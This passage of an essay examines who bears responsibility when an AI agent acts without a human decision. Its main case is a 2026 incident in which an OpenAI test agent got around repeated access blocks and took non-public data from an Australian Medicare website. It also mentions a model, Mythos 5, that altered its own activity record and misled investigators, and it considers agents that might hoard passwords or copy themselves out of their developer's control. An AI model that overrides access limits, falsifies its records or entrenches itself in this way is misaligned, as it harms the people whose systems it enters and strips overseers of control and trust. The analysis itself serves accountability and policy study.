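Even this line would be hard to maintain. Officials who approve thousands of recommendations may stop reading them, so that they make the final decision only formally. A government could also hand over tender scoring one year, tax inspections the next and then welfare claims, and each step might look like delegating only a task. Software would then be doing most of what citizens experience as government, without anyone having decided to let AI govern.

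Diella's title had some democratic backing, even without a debate, because Rama had won an election and his party's members voted for his cabinet. But whether a state has surrendered a task depends on whether it still has people able to do the work, as well as on parliament's power to take the task back. If Albania let Diella choose contractors for ten years and dismissed its evaluation committees, parliament could vote to end the arrangement, but the ministries might have nobody left who knew how to judge a bid.

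## The Medicare portal breach: an AI agent acts without a human decision

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it only to research medical spending. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Unlike Diella, which had a minister's title but has made no known decisions about contracts, OpenAI's agent held no office and did something that no person seems to have decided on.

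### What the agent did and who noticed

Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test run. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare website.

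Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the website between about 4 and 5 am, Australian eastern time. |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally. |
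| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody notices that day. |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a security weakness. |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, nine days after the email. |

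OpenAI found the breach by searching records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". One person spending a minute on each run would need about 1,900 years to review a billion of them, so people could not have watched them all as they happened. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access.

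Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and argued that the website may have directed visitors to the data. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense. Albanese, by contrast, had said that the agent found a way around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests.

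The documents released later support Albanese's version. OpenAI's email described a security weakness that the agent had found and used, and the company had little reason to exaggerate it. Martin also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked OpenAI to agents that had used real attack methods on other websites in May and June, including that of a university library in New Mexico. Those agents were also doing routine research tasks. "Break-in" therefore seems a fair description, although neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote.

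### Who decided?

Staff gave the agent a research task and let it reach real websites. Managers allowed tests without the usual safeguards. Engineers trained a model that tries another approach when one fails, which is usually what people want from an agent. These choices led up to the breach, but there is no sign that any of these people chose the Medicare website or decided to break into it. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend".

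This account comes from OpenAI, which might face prosecution and so has a reason to call the breach an accident. But it is hard to believe that someone at OpenAI deliberately set out to steal Australian medicine statistics, and Transluce's findings suggest that agents were doing similar things in many places where nobody had a motive.

If the company's account is right, the agent's decision did not supervene on the attitudes of the people at OpenAI. They could all have had the same beliefs and desires that morning, and the agent could still have given up at the first refusal and reported that it could not find the figures. Nobody could have worked out the break-in from the staff's views, whereas someone who knows a court's voting rule and every judge's views can work out its verdict.

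A company can also do things its managers did not intend when an employee exceeds her instructions. Suppose a consulting firm asks a junior analyst to research medical spending, and she gets around a block on a government website to find better figures. Her employer can truthfully say that it never told her to. But a person inside the firm made the choice, and investigators can ask her whether she knew she was not allowed in and whether her manager had hinted that results mattered more than rules. Her answers might move some of the blame to the manager. She could also have had doubts when she reached the block, and stopped or asked someone. OpenAI's staff can explain why the agent was able to break in, but none of them was present when it reached the block to question whether it should go further.

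Unlike many disobedient employees, OpenAI's agent apparently broke in to finish the job it had been given. The East India Company's captains ignored their orders because they wanted to trade for themselves, so the directors could try to influence them with bonds and gratuities. Paying the agent to be loyal would have been pointless even if it had cared about money, because it was already doing what it had been asked, though by means that nobody wanted.

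### What the agent believed and wanted

Fourie summarises two classic accounts of acting intentionally. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if one can ask why the agent did it and expect the answer to give the agent's reasons. Donald Davidson added that a reason combines a belief with a favourable attitude towards something, and that the reason must cause the action. On this account, the agent in the Medicare case acted as it did because it was looking for figures on medical spending and took the website to contain them. This explains why, after failing at one health agency, it turned to another with similar data rather than to the weather bureau.

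A mistaken belief could also explain a break-in. Fourie cites a post of 30 July 2026 in which Anthropic described its investigation of three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. In a test of this kind, a model might break into a real company's system because its testers had told it that everything around it was simulated. One could say that the model was pursuing its task and mistakenly believed the system was part of the simulation.

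An explanation like this is more than a figure of speech if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose engineers run a test 100 times, giving the model good reason to think the target is simulated, and it attacks in 80 runs. They then run the test another 100 times with clear evidence that the target is real. If the model now attacks in only 5, its belief about the target evidently affects whether it attacks. If it still attacks in 80, either it doesn't care whether the target is real or it attacks out of fixed habit, and a mistaken belief doesn't explain the attacks. Engineers can repeat such a test as often as they like, which nobody can do with a ministry or a human employee.

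Even without such a test, the Medicare agent's choice of a second target is fairly good evidence that it is an intentional agent in List's sense, which is a low standard. The choice does not show that the agent knew it was doing wrong. The agent may have recognised the refusals as a prohibition, or it may have treated them as a technical fault, as people do when they reload a web page that fails to load. An outsider would need the logs to determine which, and even the logs might not be enough.

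Notes that an agent writes while it works can also be useful evidence, especially if its next steps follow from them. If it had written "they do not want me here, so I will look for another way in" just before looking for one, that would count strongly against the technical-fault explanation. Asking the model for an explanation months later would give much weaker evidence, because a new run of the same model would not remember what happened in June. It could only read the log and suggest a reason, as an outsider would.

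Models can also mislead investigators, as Mythos 5 did. Human employees lie and deceive themselves too, but an analyst remembers the day in question, and investigators can compare her story with her colleagues'. It seems best to treat a model's account of its reasons as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

This matters for OpenAI's investigation because the company is using its own AI models to help review the records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. No human team could read that much. But if the reviewing models have the same tendencies as the models under review, they may fail to flag conduct that a person would find alarming, so people still need to check samples of their work.

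### The companies answered

In practice the companies answered for what their agents had done. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its own response. It promised money for the country's cyber defences and a local task force. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, then flew from the United States to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's representatives told the same committee that they had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

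Kwon gave the committee a better answer about the delay than about the break-in. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to tell those affected even when its information was incomplete. People had made the decision to wait, so he could give their reason, accept that it was a bad one and promise to act differently. He could explain the break-in only by saying that agents "can be used in an accidental way".

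The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The government was also slow, but it took nine days, compared with the almost twelve weeks between the breach and the email. According to the review, officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for an incident of this kind.

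Fourie writes that nobody has ascribed similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to any particular agent, whether the company or the individual developers who set up the tests. That seems too strong for the Australian case, where OpenAI apologised as a company, but he is right that the act is hard to attribute to any individual. He suggests that legislators might one day give capable AI systems limited legal agency, in addition to their developers' responsibility. It is not clear what this would have added here, because Australia wanted an apology, better reporting and safer testing, which only OpenAI could provide.

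Courts and tribunals have also held the company responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that Moffatt could book at full price and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and denied that it was liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

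The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also easier than the Medicare breach, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to speak to customers, whereas nobody had sent OpenAI's agent to the Medicare site. But the tribunal did not need to ask how the chatbot produced its answer or whether anyone at the airline had approved it. The same reasoning would let a court hold a company responsible for an AI agent's act without determining who decided on it.

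*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the ruling alongside *Mobley v Workday*, also from 2024. In that case, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its application-screening software, so the alleged agent was the company rather than the software.

Blycha and colleagues also argue that companies cannot excuse themselves by saying an AI agent is unpredictable. Negligence generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Now that companies have published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, anyone who deploys one should expect more such cases. This argument will be very strong against a company whose agent breaks into a government website next year. It is somewhat weaker for June 2026, when OpenAI could say that no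 such case was known, although Transluce traced similar activity back to May.

A court may soon have to consider the question. On 16 November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its models, including one in July that affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about safety. California's complaint is about how the company organised its work, so the state does not have to identify anyone who chose to attack Hugging Face.

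Criminal law is harder to apply. Under Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to data, a person must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and it is hard to see who at OpenAI would meet both conditions. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

On 10 November his government announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider making it a crime for a company to develop a model that engages in harmful conduct and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. If this became law, prosecutors would no longer need to find a person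 who chose the act, just as British prosecutors no longer need a guilty senior manager to convict a company of corporate manslaughter.

Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun fits the duty to take care, but it describes the agent less well, because an agent, unlike a gun, can look for another target when its first attempt fails.

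These laws would still depend on someone discovering the breach. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have found out if OpenAI had not emailed. Blycha and colleagues want every AI agent registered to an identifiable person or company, so that its actions can be traced as they happen. Registration would help a website operator who notices an agent find out whose it is. It would help less when an agent gets past a website's refusals unnoticed, unless the company running the agent has to keep records that outsiders can inspect.

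### Whose power was it?

The agent arguably exercised power of its own. It selected the target, got past the blocks and affected people who had never dealt with OpenAI. The website went offline, analysts worked through the night, and a government added to its plans for new laws. But one could also argue that OpenAI exercised power badly through the agent, much as a haulage firm does when it sends out a lorry with faulty brakes.

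The second description fits the June breach better, even though the agent made the decision. OpenAI supplied the model, the computers and the task, and could end the run at any time. As far as OpenAI's review could tell, the agent did not keep a way back into the website. The breach was serious, but it did not give the agent control of Medicare.

OpenAI's power lasted much longer. It knew about the breach by 12 August and could choose when to tell Australia. In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The official review recommends encouraging AI companies to do research in Australia, partly "to maximise leverage" with them. Australia's practical difficulty was dealing with a large foreign company that knew more than Australia did.

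The number of incidents is also evidence that the company is responsible. One agent breaking into one website may be a freak event, but when a company has to notify more than 100 organisations, something is wrong with how it trains, tests or supervises its models, whatever each agent decided. If OpenAI changes its methods and the break-ins stop, that will be further evidence that it had the power to prevent them.

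The evidence would favour the other description if agents kept breaking into systems after their developer had seriously tried to train them not to, or if they hid their actions from the developer. Mythos 5 came closest to this when it altered the record of its own activity, but it did so during a test that people were able to investigate and report.

Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept its position against its operator's wishes, as the East India Company kept the revenue of Bengal when ministers wanted it for the Crown. An agent might do this by saving stolen passwords for later use or by copying itself to machines its developer does not control. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 on whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre, and they think models may soon be able to do so. Developers can test whether an agent is willing to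 keep its position, as well as whether it is able to, by ordering it to stop halfway through a task and checking whether it gives up the access it has gained.
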